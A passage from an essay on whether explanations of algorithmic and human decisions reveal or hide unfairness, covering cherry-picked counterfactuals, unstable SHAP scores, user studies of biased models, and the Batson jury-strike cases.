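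The income rule fails this test too. District made no difference to the 250 applicants below the income standard, because the lender would have declined them wherever they lived. It did determine the outcome for the 60. The 690 people the lender approved would also have been declined if they had lived in the wrong district, though they had no reason to notice. The income rule might be good enough for a manager who only wants a rough forecast of next year's lending. But it leaves out the most important fact for judging whether the lender treats people fairly, which is that where applicants live can determine whether they get a loan.

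### Choosing among true explanations

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender called Bob, whose model considers income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice's loan application, and she asks why. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Alice finds this reasonable. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan.

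Bob told her the truth about the model, and his advice worked. But he knew another true explanation, that she would have been accepted if she had identified as male. He had also said that he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, and this one changes only one. Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked when it isn't the best available by the provider's real criterion. A provider can therefore cherry-pick without saying anything false about the model, although Bob would be lying if he claimed to have followed his stated preference.

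This definition depends on which criterion Bob uses. If he had preferred explanations that people can act on, he could have given Alice the same answer without cherry-picking. That preference is reasonable, because an applicant who wants a loan next year can do more with advice about her income than with a remark about her gender. But an explanation has to mention a person's gender or ethnicity to reveal discrimination and help them complain about it. A well-meaning lender that gives only practical advice may therefore conceal its bias as effectively as Bob does.

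Hinns and colleagues also studied whether an outside auditor could detect the selection. Detection was often difficult even with full access to the stated procedure, because honest explanations varied so much that the selected ones did not stand out. In one test, an auditor who examined ten explanations would have found nothing wrong, while one who examined a hundred would have found eight that were worse than the stated criterion allowed. An auditor who reproduces an explanation confirms that the procedure can generate it, but does not rule out that someone withheld a less convenient one. The experiments relied mainly on one set of census data and one family of methods, so the figures could differ for other data or methods.

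### When honest methods disagree

An institution can also get a misleading explanation from a standard method that it uses in good faith. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and in the applicant's favour in another.

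The researchers then compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, the American risk score, with seven features that included age, sex and race. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has more features.

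Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of cases, people chose a method because of its theory or how recent it was, and in another third because its explanation fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because someone who already believes a system is fair will tend to find a fair-looking explanation more plausible. One participant noticed that the Gradient × Input method had treated only age and race as important, which could have been a sign of bias. Participants chose this method in only 7% of disagreements, the lowest share of the six methods, though they may have had other reasons for avoiding it.

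A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies SHAP, one of the most common ways to calculate feature-importance scores. SHAP measures what each feature adds to the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other features. With 16 features, an exact calculation would need 2^15 = 32,768 combinations for each feature, so the usual versions use a sample of them. They also fill in the features that a combination leaves out with values from other people in the data, often a random sample of 100.

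Suppose a model gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of income and one for every $1,000 of savings. In a model this simple, a feature's SHAP score is the applicant's points for that feature minus the sample average, so the score depends on which sample is used.

| | Applicant | First sample's average | Score | Second sample's average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | 30 | 40 | −10 | 34 | −4 |
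| Savings ($1,000s) | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 | −7 |

The main reason for the low total is income in the first run and savings in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Samples of 100 people would rarely differ this much, but a small difference between samples is enough to reverse the order of two features with similar scores.

Hwang and colleagues give an example from the German credit data in which a model confidently refused an applicant. The first run of the explanation method gave the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's length as the main reasons, while a second run gave her savings, current account and credit history. Such complete changes were unusual in those data, where the usual leading feature came first in about 96% of runs. But in a much larger set of credit records, a neural network's leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, and a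 better sampling method only reduced this to 32%. Another variant gave much more consistent answers, but they often differed from those calculated with all the background data.

A lender that prints the list from the first run is accurately reporting one calculation, and may not know that a second run would have produced a different list. But calling that list "the reasons for our decision" gives a false impression. If the district came first in one run and fifth in the next, whether an applicant in group B learned of it could depend on chance.

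The problem may be more fundamental than unstable calculations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that fairwashing is a structural risk of all post-hoc explanation, not only a form of attack. To know whether group membership affects how a model treats people, we need to know what would happen if someone's group changed and everything else relevant stayed the same. We cannot learn this from past records without making assumptions about causes. For example, if everyone in certain districts belongs to group B, the records contain no otherwise identical applicant from group A to compare them with.

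### Respectable reasons

Suppose the lender stops using surrogates and writes to the 60 applicants: "We declined your application because past defaults in your district predict future losses." This is the rule the model applied, and it may well be why the managers adopted it. But the letter does not mention that the district is a proxy for group membership, or that the rule denied loans to 60 of the 150 qualified applicants in group B and to nobody in group A.

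The hospital could have sent letters based on its risk score that sounded just as reasonable. A Black patient could have been told, correctly, that she did not qualify for extra help because her predicted costs were low. She would not have learned from the letter why cost was a poor guide to her health.

An interpretable model does not solve this problem. An applicant could follow the arithmetic of a scorecard that includes "district: minus 40 points" without knowing who lives in which district.

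Almost every financial fact about a person is correlated with some group, so a letter listing all the correlations would be useless. But the lender could be required to disclose those that make a large difference to a group's chances, as the districts do here. Applicants could then argue about whether the rule is fair, which they cannot do if they don't know that district is correlated with group membership. Disclosure would not settle the question, since defaults may really be more common in those districts.

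### What a reassuring explanation does

Bob's explanation left Alice unaware that she had a strong complaint against him. She spent two years improving an application that he would have accepted from a man. People often judge a misleading truth less harshly than a lie, partly because the listener could have asked another question, but Alice had no reason to ask one, and Bob relied on that. According to the argument from autonomy, he would have wronged her even if she could not have got the loan anywhere else, because he prevented her from understanding her own situation.

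Applicants who distrust an explanation may not be much better off than those who accept it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that when an explanation conflicts with a person's intuition, there must be an error somewhere, but that this is not enough to justify overturning the decision, because the error might be in the model, the explanation or the person's own judgement. It also points out that many incompatible models usually fit the data about equally well. Another model might have approved the applicant, but the applicant would not learn this from an explanation of the lender's model.

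Explanations can also reassure the people in charge. A manager who has read that the model follows the income standard 94% of the time can sincerely tell a regulator that it is fair, and her sincerity makes her more convincing than a liar would be. Without the explanation, she would at least know that she didn't understand how the model worked. She is still partly to blame, because she could have asked who the other 6% were, which is 60 people out of 1,000 applicants.

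The effect on reform is less certain, because a reassuring explanation may weaken the demand for change, while an accurate explanation of a bad rule can strengthen it. An institution that has spent money on explanations can point to them when critics demand changes, and critics who have won a duty to explain may find it hard to win anything else. Vredenburgh herself warns that when there are very few routes to something people need, they naturally want detailed advice on how to succeed, but it may be better to create more routes. A town with a single lender might benefit more from a second one than from clearer refusal letters. But the averaging rule behind Robodebt and the formula behind Britain's A-level grades became targets for reform once people understood them.

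Bob deserves more blame than a lender that trusted the first run of a standard method, because he meant to mislead. But the applicant is equally misinformed in both cases and may lose the same loan. If applicants could get a correction only by proving that someone meant to mislead them, most of the people described above would not get one.

### Simple rules for complex systems

This objection applies to Vredenburgh's proposal. In *The Right to Explanation* she asks institutions for a high-level description of their rules, and that description can be only approximately true. Institutions can therefore make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler rules. One technique she mentions is to build a simpler version of the algorithm and test whether its outputs match the original's on new cases. The lender's income rule would do well on such a test.

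She recognises that simple models can give people an illusion of understanding, which leaves more room for unfair decisions. However, she thinks banning complex models everywhere would sacrifice too much, because accurate ones can help to distribute benefits and burdens fairly. In reply, she relies first on free experts, who she thinks could handle many of the troubling cases. An adviser who met enough of the 60 applicants could notice the pattern, but one who read only Alice's letter would find that the letter was true. To discover what Bob had left out, the adviser would need to compare Alice with men who had the same income and experience, or test the model.

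Vredenburgh also suggests that when an institution distributes benefits, the free experts could be AI systems that generate explanations on request. This would be cheap, but these systems could mislead people in the same ways, and an applicant might end up checking one post-hoc explanation against another.

For cases that experts cannot handle, she relies on her ban on opaque procedures where serious harms or entitlements are at stake and people cannot learn how to comply. Since she treats credit as an entitlement in her discussion of American law, this ban seems to rule out the lender's model. But a regulator who accepted the income rule as an adequate description of the model would conclude that applicants could learn how to comply, and would allow it. The regulator therefore needs a way to tell whether the description is adequate before applying her principle.

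Her principle for benefits allows more abstract explanations because equal opportunity requires only that people be equally well placed relative to one another, not that they reach any absolute level of understanding. Even a very abstract explanation can meet this weaker requirement, but the income rule does not. It gives the right answer for all 800 applicants in group A and the wrong one for 60 of the 200 in group B. Someone in A who raises her income to the required level will get a loan, while someone in B who follows the same advice may not.

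Vredenburgh would also adjust the duty to the society. Where poorer people depend heavily on credit, lenders would owe them more personal explanations. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, understanding any one of them would matter less. Variety would also give some protection against misleading explanations, since an applicant misled by one bank could still get a loan from another. It would not help the 60, though, if every bank marked down the same districts.

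Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, examine the common view that only high-stakes decisions create a right to an explanation. This view may put too much weight on the stakes. Misleading explanations are a difficult case for it, because a bias can do harm through many small decisions. Kyle Behm was rejected for one low-skill job at a time, and no single refusal determined his future. If each employer had sent him a plausible but misleading explanation, he might never have suspected that the personality tests were the common factor.

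### Which requirement the objection defeats

A false explanation can help victims expose bias if the institution has to keep to it. The published income rule, which hid the bias from the regulator, is false about the 60 applicants, but each of them knows her own income. If the lender must either follow the rule or give a separate reason for every exception, any of them can show a payslip and demand the loan or a better answer. This works only if the rule is precise. If the lender writes that it considers "income and other relevant factors", no refusal can contradict it.

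The objection therefore succeeds against a duty that a lender can meet with any plausible account of its model, such as a duty to provide a surrogate model with high overall fidelity or to give each applicant one true counterfactual. It also succeeds against Vredenburgh's proposal insofar as she accepts approximately true rules without asking which people they are wrong about, though her principle of equal opportunity gives her a reason to ask.

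This argument does not defeat a duty to disclose the rule that actually decides, and if anything supports it, because deceptions that rely on a surrogate need the explanation to differ from the model. If Bob had used a scorecard and let Alice read it, she would have seen the points for gender that he preferred not to mention. The applicants in group B would still need more than the scorecard, because the effect of the districts on their group becomes visible only when somebody counts the refusals.

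## Do explanations help people notice unfairness?

Applicants cannot count the lender's refusals, so noticing unfairness depends largely on what they and the loan officers can work out from an explanation. Researchers have tested this by building biased models, explaining them in different ways and recording how people respond.

The experiments measure how fair a system seems to people, whether they detect a bias the researchers know is there, and whether they make fairer decisions with the system's help. Any one of these can improve without the others. If the lender added explanations to its letters, applicants might rate it as fairer without noticing the role of the districts. A loan officer might notice their role and still decline the same 60 people, because she assumes the model's output reflects something she doesn't know.

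Claims about explanation often blur these differences. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) analysed 175 articles and found seven typical claims. Three are about discovering or judging unfairness, two are about reducing it, and one is about making people feel that a system is fair. The remaining claim is that explanations help achieve fairness, without specifying what kind or for whom.

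### Accurate but irrelevant information

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built an extremely unfair model to predict whether candidates will pass the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States take to become lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, ignoring their grades and test scores. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

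The researchers asked 83 people to predict the results of eight candidates. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. The information was accurate, but none of it showed which features the model used. The short profiles also made the rule harder to spot, because they gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, and only a fraction of the Black men had really failed.

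People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Agreeing with a model that is usually right isn't necessarily a mistake, but these people were also more likely to agree with it when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). Their mean trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the least information. Nobody fully identified the rule, and only three people, one in each group, identified part of it. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned problems with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group.

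Extra information also raised ratings of the model's fairness across races. On a seven-point scale, people with the least information gave it 3.9, and the other two groups gave it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. With fewer than 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

A more important limit is that no group saw what the model used. If the screen had stated that the prediction depended only on race and gender, many people would probably have objected. So the results are not evidence against explanations that identify the real grounds of a decision, but they are a good reason not to assume that more information gives people more understanding. The lender could show accurate charts of an applicant's income and savings, and a loan officer might become more confident in the model without learning anything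 about districts.

### Telling people that the model is biased

A more direct approach is to tell people how biased the model is. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 members of the public decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the COMPAS data so that Black and White candidates had the same criminal histories and reoffended equally often, and did the same for men and women.

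Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the system was, which ethnic group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right half the time.

People treated the groups more equally with the charts than on their own, and the difference was significant on most measures. Daish and colleagues describe the improvement over AI recommendations without charts as marginal. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. When asked about the bias, people correctly identified its size only 65% of the time and the group it harmed only 60% of the time, although the chart showed both.

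This is the most encouraging recent result, but it could also be explained by the number of decisions people made: 8 alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap between groups, whichever group it favoured. Gaps measured this way shrink as people make more decisions, even if nobody becomes fairer.

To see why, imagine someone who tosses a coin for every candidate. Among four Black and four White candidates, the coin might deny parole to three from one group and two from the other, which is a gap of 25 percentage points without any bias. With n candidates in each group, the average gap from coin tossing is

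C(2n, n) ÷ 2^(2n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. With four candidates in each group, this gives 70 ÷ 256, or 27.3%. The table compares such gaps with the ones in the experiment.

| | Decisions per person | Average racial gap in parole denials (points) | Average gap from coin tossing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
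| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The gaps in the experiment are almost exactly what coin tossing would produce, and the gaps between men and women were below that level in all three conditions. The match is so close that the experiment gives little reason to think the charts made anyone fairer. It does not prove that the charts had no effect, since people do not decide by tossing coins, and chance gaps are smaller for someone who denies parole to very few or nearly all candidates. Daish and colleagues also report that they simulated the design beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference. Still, a version with equal numbers of decisions would be a much better test.

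### Gender and a proxy for gender

Feature-importance scores do not directly show a model's overall bias, so people have to recognise unfairness themselves. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether 350 members of the public could recognise it when judging if loan applicants would repay on time.

The researchers took real loan records, gave each borrower an invented gender, and arranged the data so that women repaid late more often than men. A model trained on these data favoured men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college and so served as a proxy for gender. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. The ratio of these rates, 40% to 60%,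 is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw bars showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. People rated the model as less fair when the bars showed gender counting against women, but their ratings did not change significantly when the bars showed a women's college counting against an applicant. So the explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy.

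In both cases, however, people who saw the bars approved fewer women than people who did not. Those who saw the effect of gender recognised the bias and still made less fair decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Some written comments support this. Participants without the bars judged the universities by their own impressions, while some who saw the bars wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college, apparently because the model had marked her down for it.

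The bars also made people's decisions more accurate. But the researchers had arranged the data so that women were more likely to repay late, so participants who followed the model's bias would have been right more often. A real lender that measured only accuracy might conclude from such a result that its explanations were working well.

Before participants judged a second set of applicants, the researchers told them that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some participants in the university conditions which universities had mostly female students. People who saw the bars and learned both facts were more likely to recognise the proxy bias, and they approved more women than before. Their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither bars nor disclosures. The disclosures seem mainly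 to have undone the harm from the bars. Some of the change may also have come from practice, because no group judged the second set without a disclosure.

Some participants who knew about the bias still did not judge the model to be unfair. One suspected that a college on the list was a women's college but could not tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating. Another reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

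A loan officer who reads "district: minus 0.8" is in the same position as the participants who saw the universities, unless she also has figures on how districts and approvals differ by group.

### The same advice with different reasons

In Goyal's experiment, people with and without explanations saw different applicants drawn from the same data. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) gave everyone the same advice and changed only the explanation. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with an AI model recommending an answer. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she".

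The highlighted words came from two real models, one trained on job-related words and the other on gendered words. The researchers chose biographies that both models labelled the same way. Both models mislabelled the same three women professors as teachers and the same three men teachers as professors.

On a five-point scale, people gave an average fairness rating of 3.53 to the model whose explanations showed job-related words and 2.54 to the one whose explanations showed gendered words. This was a reasonable response to a question about the models' procedures, because the second model did rely on gendered words. But the higher rating did not mean that the first model made fewer sexist mistakes, since both models made the same mistakes.

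People who saw gendered words overrode more recommendations than those who saw job-related words, but they were no better at telling which recommendations were wrong. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. Six of the 14 biographies described women whom the model classified as teachers, three correctly and three incorrectly. A participant who suspected sexism and overrode all six recommendations would correct three mistakes and make three new ones.

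Such overrides can still reduce the gap between groups. Without explanations, people mislabelled women professors as teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. This gap fell to 9.7 points among people who saw gendered words, and grew among those who saw job-related words. The gendered explanations therefore made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. But part of the reduction came from mislabelling more men professors as teachers, which may distribute mistakes more fairly but does not reflect a better understanding of the candidates.

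Rejecting a recommendation because it uses gender can also make decisions less fair. Deck and colleagues point out that including a sensitive feature sometimes makes a model fairer. For example, students from richer groups may be able to pay for coaching and retake an admissions test, so the same score can mean different things in different groups. A model that uses group membership may be correcting for this, but someone who sees only that it used group membership could mistake the correction for discrimination.

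### Biased advice for doctors

Professionals might do better because they can recognise irrelevant features. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with more than 450 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They assessed two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw images explaining the predictions.

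The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, and the explanations made this fairly plain to anyone who understood them. For patients over 80, the explanations highlighted areas of low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes these areas as irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised it by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points was not statistically significant, so the trial gives no good evidence that the explanations protected patients from the biased advice.

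This trial measured diagnostic mistakes and did not compare how clinicians treated different social groups. It also used written cases, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. But it is evidence against the idea that professional knowledge is enough to spot a flawed model from its explanations. A doctor can know that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia without realising that a highlighted area is one the model relied on.

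Explanations may add little even when the AI's advice is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The second increase was not significant.

### Why a higher fairness rating is not evidence of fairness

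Explanations can make people feel more fairly treated. In a loan scenario with 267 participants, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* found that explanations contributed to people's sense that they had received fair information, and that the chance to contest a decision contributed to their sense that the procedure was fair. These feelings matter to applicants, and lenders have good reason to care about them, but they don't measure how lenders treat people.

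Ratings also depend on things that have little to do with a system's fairness. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people tended to regard unfavourable decisions as unfair whatever the explanation. In another experiment, explanations raised ratings of fairness even though the researchers had described the system as unfair. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles, whereas an applicant normally sees only one.

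A rise in ratings would be evidence of fairness only if fair systems produced it more often than unfair ones. Suppose our lender sends everyone a letter stating the income rule, which it doesn't follow, and its average rating rises from three to five. Another lender that does follow the rule could send the same letter and get the same rise. A regulator who knew only the ratings could not tell the two lenders apart.

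If regulators rewarded high ratings, lenders would also have a reason to choose explanations that hide problems. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews on what he calls "denunciatory power", an explanation's ability to reveal an unfair incident. He found that providers who want to avoid negative feedback have an incentive to choose the explanation with the least denunciatory power.

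Sometimes a fall in ratings is the desired result. When Goyal and colleagues showed people that gender counted against women, lower ratings indicated that they had noticed. Deck and colleagues therefore think the aim should often be appropriate perceptions, which are favourable if and only if the system is fair. To test for this, researchers need to explain both a fair model and an unfair one. The following ratings out of seven are invented.

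| | Fair model | Unfair model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation X | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Explanation Y | 5.2 | 2.4 |

A company that wanted high ratings would choose explanation X, but only explanation Y helps people tell the models apart. Correll et al., Goyal et al. and Schoeffer et al. all compared explanations of biased models, so their experiments cannot show whether the same explanations would lead people to trust a fair model.

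### Which explanations have helped, and whom

The clearest success is that members of the public noticed direct gender bias when explanations showed gender counting against women. They also needed statistics about the groups to notice bias through a proxy. There is much less evidence that explanations lead to fairer decisions. The best evidence comes from explanations with gendered words, which narrowed the gap in errors between men and women but didn't help people spot the model's mistakes. Explanations made no clear difference for doctors given biased advice.

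These experiments apply more to loan officers than to applicants, because participants judged other people and saw at least eight cases each, which gave them some chance to notice a pattern. An applicant usually sees only the explanation of her own refusal. Deck and colleagues cite a formal proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that a person who sees only one explanation from a remote system cannot detect whether it has been manipulated. But an applicant has more reason to investigate than a paid participant, and knows facts about herself that the lender may have got wrong.

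## Do people who must give reasons decide more fairly?

Suppose the lender replaces its model with loan officers who must give a written reason for every refusal. An applicant could then question the person who turned her down. Many people would expect this to be fairer, and it would be if officers report the reasons that actually moved them, or if having to write a reason makes them more careful. Psychologists have studied both possibilities for decades. American courts have also tested the idea since 1986, when the Supreme Court began requiring prosecutors suspected of discrimination to explain why they had removed jurors.

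### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In the best-known one, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from 12% on the far left to 17%, 31% and 40% on the far right. No one gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by citing reasons that would normally make such a choice sensible.

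The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that the position of the stockings may have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers work from left to right and favour the latest pair when they notice no difference, "this pair seemed a little better" could be an accurate report of why they chose it. The shoppers also had no good reason to prefer any pair, whereas a loan officer can consider real differences between applicants.

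Using a method known as choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to justify their choice. Most people did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. So people can give reasons for a choice they never made, but this does not mean they are usually wrong about why they made the choices they did.

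### Criteria that move with the candidate

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, looked for the same kind of mistake that people made about stockings and faces, but in hiring and college admissions, where such mistakes can harm people. In one of their six studies, participants played the manager of a construction company and chose among candidates for a senior post. Of the two leading candidates, one had more education and the other more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials, while others saw names that showed which was the man and which was the woman.

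| | Initials only | Man more educated | Woman more educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more educated candidate | 76% | 75% | 43% |
| Ranked education above experience | 48% | 50% | 22% |

Education mattered much less to participants when the woman had more of it. They could reject her without saying anything unreasonable, because experience is a good reason to hire a construction manager. A rejected woman who read one participant's explanation would have found nothing wrong with it, because the bias appears only in a comparison between people who saw different names.

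Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants evaluated a man or a woman, described as either streetwise or well educated, for the job of police chief. They rated whichever strength the man had as more important for the job, although they did not think he was more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same description. When the job was professor of women's studies, they favoured women. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidate's gender.

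People in these experiments may not have been deliberately hiding bias. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified the choice. A second study indicated that the justifications arose while participants were still evaluating the candidates, not just afterwards as a strategy.

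This makes a reason harder to distinguish from a rationalisation. A manager may come to value experience because the man has it, and then really choose him for his experience. If someone asks her why she chose him, she can answer sincerely yet leave out why experience came to matter so much. Ana could not have told whether the museum panel changed its criteria because of an honest discovery or in the same way as this manager.

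Norton and colleagues found the same shift in decisions that favoured an out-group, where people also inflated the value of their preferred candidates' qualifications. In separate research on college admissions, White participants who preferred Black applicants cited non-racial criteria as often as those who preferred White applicants. People seem reluctant to say that race influenced them, whichever group it led them to favour.

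Uhlmann helped repeat the police chief experiment on a much larger scale, and the results, published in 2020, were different. Male participants favoured the female candidates, and the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria participants endorsed. People who saw themselves as especially objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women, the reverse of the original finding. Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, or participants may have learned to recognise a study of sexism, since those who had taken part in similar research tended to favour women. Either way, the 2005 experiment is not good evidence of how employers treat women now. It is also unclear how often people shift their criteria outside the laboratory.

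Some other evidence also suggests that committing to criteria in advance helps. In 2019 Charles Ebersole gave people conflicting studies of whether young children do better at home or in day care. People tended to think better of whichever research method had produced the result they already believed, but those who had judged the methods before seeing the results did not.

### Batson and the duty to explain

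In American trials, the lawyers on each side may remove a limited number of prospective jurors without having to show that they are unfit. These removals are called peremptory challenges, or strikes. In a Kentucky burglary trial, the prosecutor struck all four Black people on the panel, and an all-White jury convicted James Batson, who was Black. The Supreme Court ruled in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race, and set out a procedure for enforcing the rule:

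1. The defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for the strike.
3. The judge decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the ruling but predicted that it would not end discrimination. He wrote that any prosecutor could think of a neutral reason for excluding a juror, and that judges would find it hard to second-guess. He also worried about prosecutors who deceived themselves. A prosecutor might find a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" but not think this of a White juror who behaved the same way. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory challenges.

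The Court made it easier to satisfy the duty to give a reason in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), which arose from a robbery trial in Missouri. The prosecutor said he struck one Black man from the jury because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard, and another because of his moustache and beard. An appeals court thought that a reason should relate to a person's ability to serve as a juror, but the Supreme Court held that a reason need not be persuasive, or even plausible, to meet the duty. The judge considers whether the reason is believable only when deciding if the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

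This is logical because the defendant has the burden of proving discrimination, and a silly reason is not necessarily a racist one. The Court added that judges would probably see through fantastic excuses. But to act on her doubts, a judge must conclude that a lawyer she may see in court every week discriminated on purpose and lied about it. A prosecutor who has deceived himself is even harder to catch, because he gives his reason sincerely.

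Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton tested the procedure in an experiment published in 2007. College students, law students and practising lawyers played a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. They had to strike one of two prospective jurors, either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or a man who had doubts about statistical evidence. The researchers varied which of the two was Black. Participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% of the time when he was White. They rarely mentioned race, and tended to cite the journalist's knowledge of police misconduct when he was Black and the other man's doubts about statistics when the other man was Black. A prosecutor could honestly worry about either, so each explanation would easily have met the standard in *Purkett*.

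### What happened in the courts

Evidence from real trials points the same way. David Baldus and colleagues studied 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997, a period spanning several years before and after *Batson*. They found that prosecutors struck 51% of the Black jurors they could have struck and 26% of the others, and that the Supreme Court's rulings had made little difference. In North Carolina, Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien examined the 1990–2010 trials of 173 people on death row and found that prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black jurors and 25.7% of the rest.

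These gaps do not prove that any particular strike was racist. For example, Black Americans are more likely to distrust the police, and prosecutors have an interest in avoiding jurors who do. But the gap in North Carolina remained substantial after the researchers accounted for such differences.

The death penalty clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed 683 decisions by California's intermediate appeals courts between 2006 and 2018 in which defendants had complained about strikes. The courts found a violation in only 18 of them, or 2.6%.

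In 1987 a Georgia prosecutor struck all four eligible Black jurors from the trial of Timothy Foster and gave a long list of reasons for each. The courts accepted these reasons, and Foster was sentenced to death. Years later his lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes, in which someone had highlighted the names of the Black jurors and marked them with a "B". The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2016, but it probably would not have rejected the prosecutor's reasons without the notes.

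Comparing the jurors a prosecutor strikes with those he keeps can expose a false reason. Suppose that over many trials a prosecutor meets 20 Black and 20 White jurors who say they distrust the police. He strikes 16 of the Black jurors and six of the White ones, citing their distrust each time. They do all distrust the police, but that cannot be his whole reason, because he kept 14 White jurors who felt the same way. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) the Supreme Court relied on such side-by-side comparisons. But a single trial may contain only one or two similar jurors, and no two people are alike in every respect, so a prosecutor can usually point to some other difference.

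*Batson* may have stopped some prosecutors from making strikes they could not explain, and the explanations gave courts a record to check. But it is also good evidence that a duty to give reasons does little when almost any reason is accepted and the person checking the reason has to prove a motive.

### Dropping the search for intent

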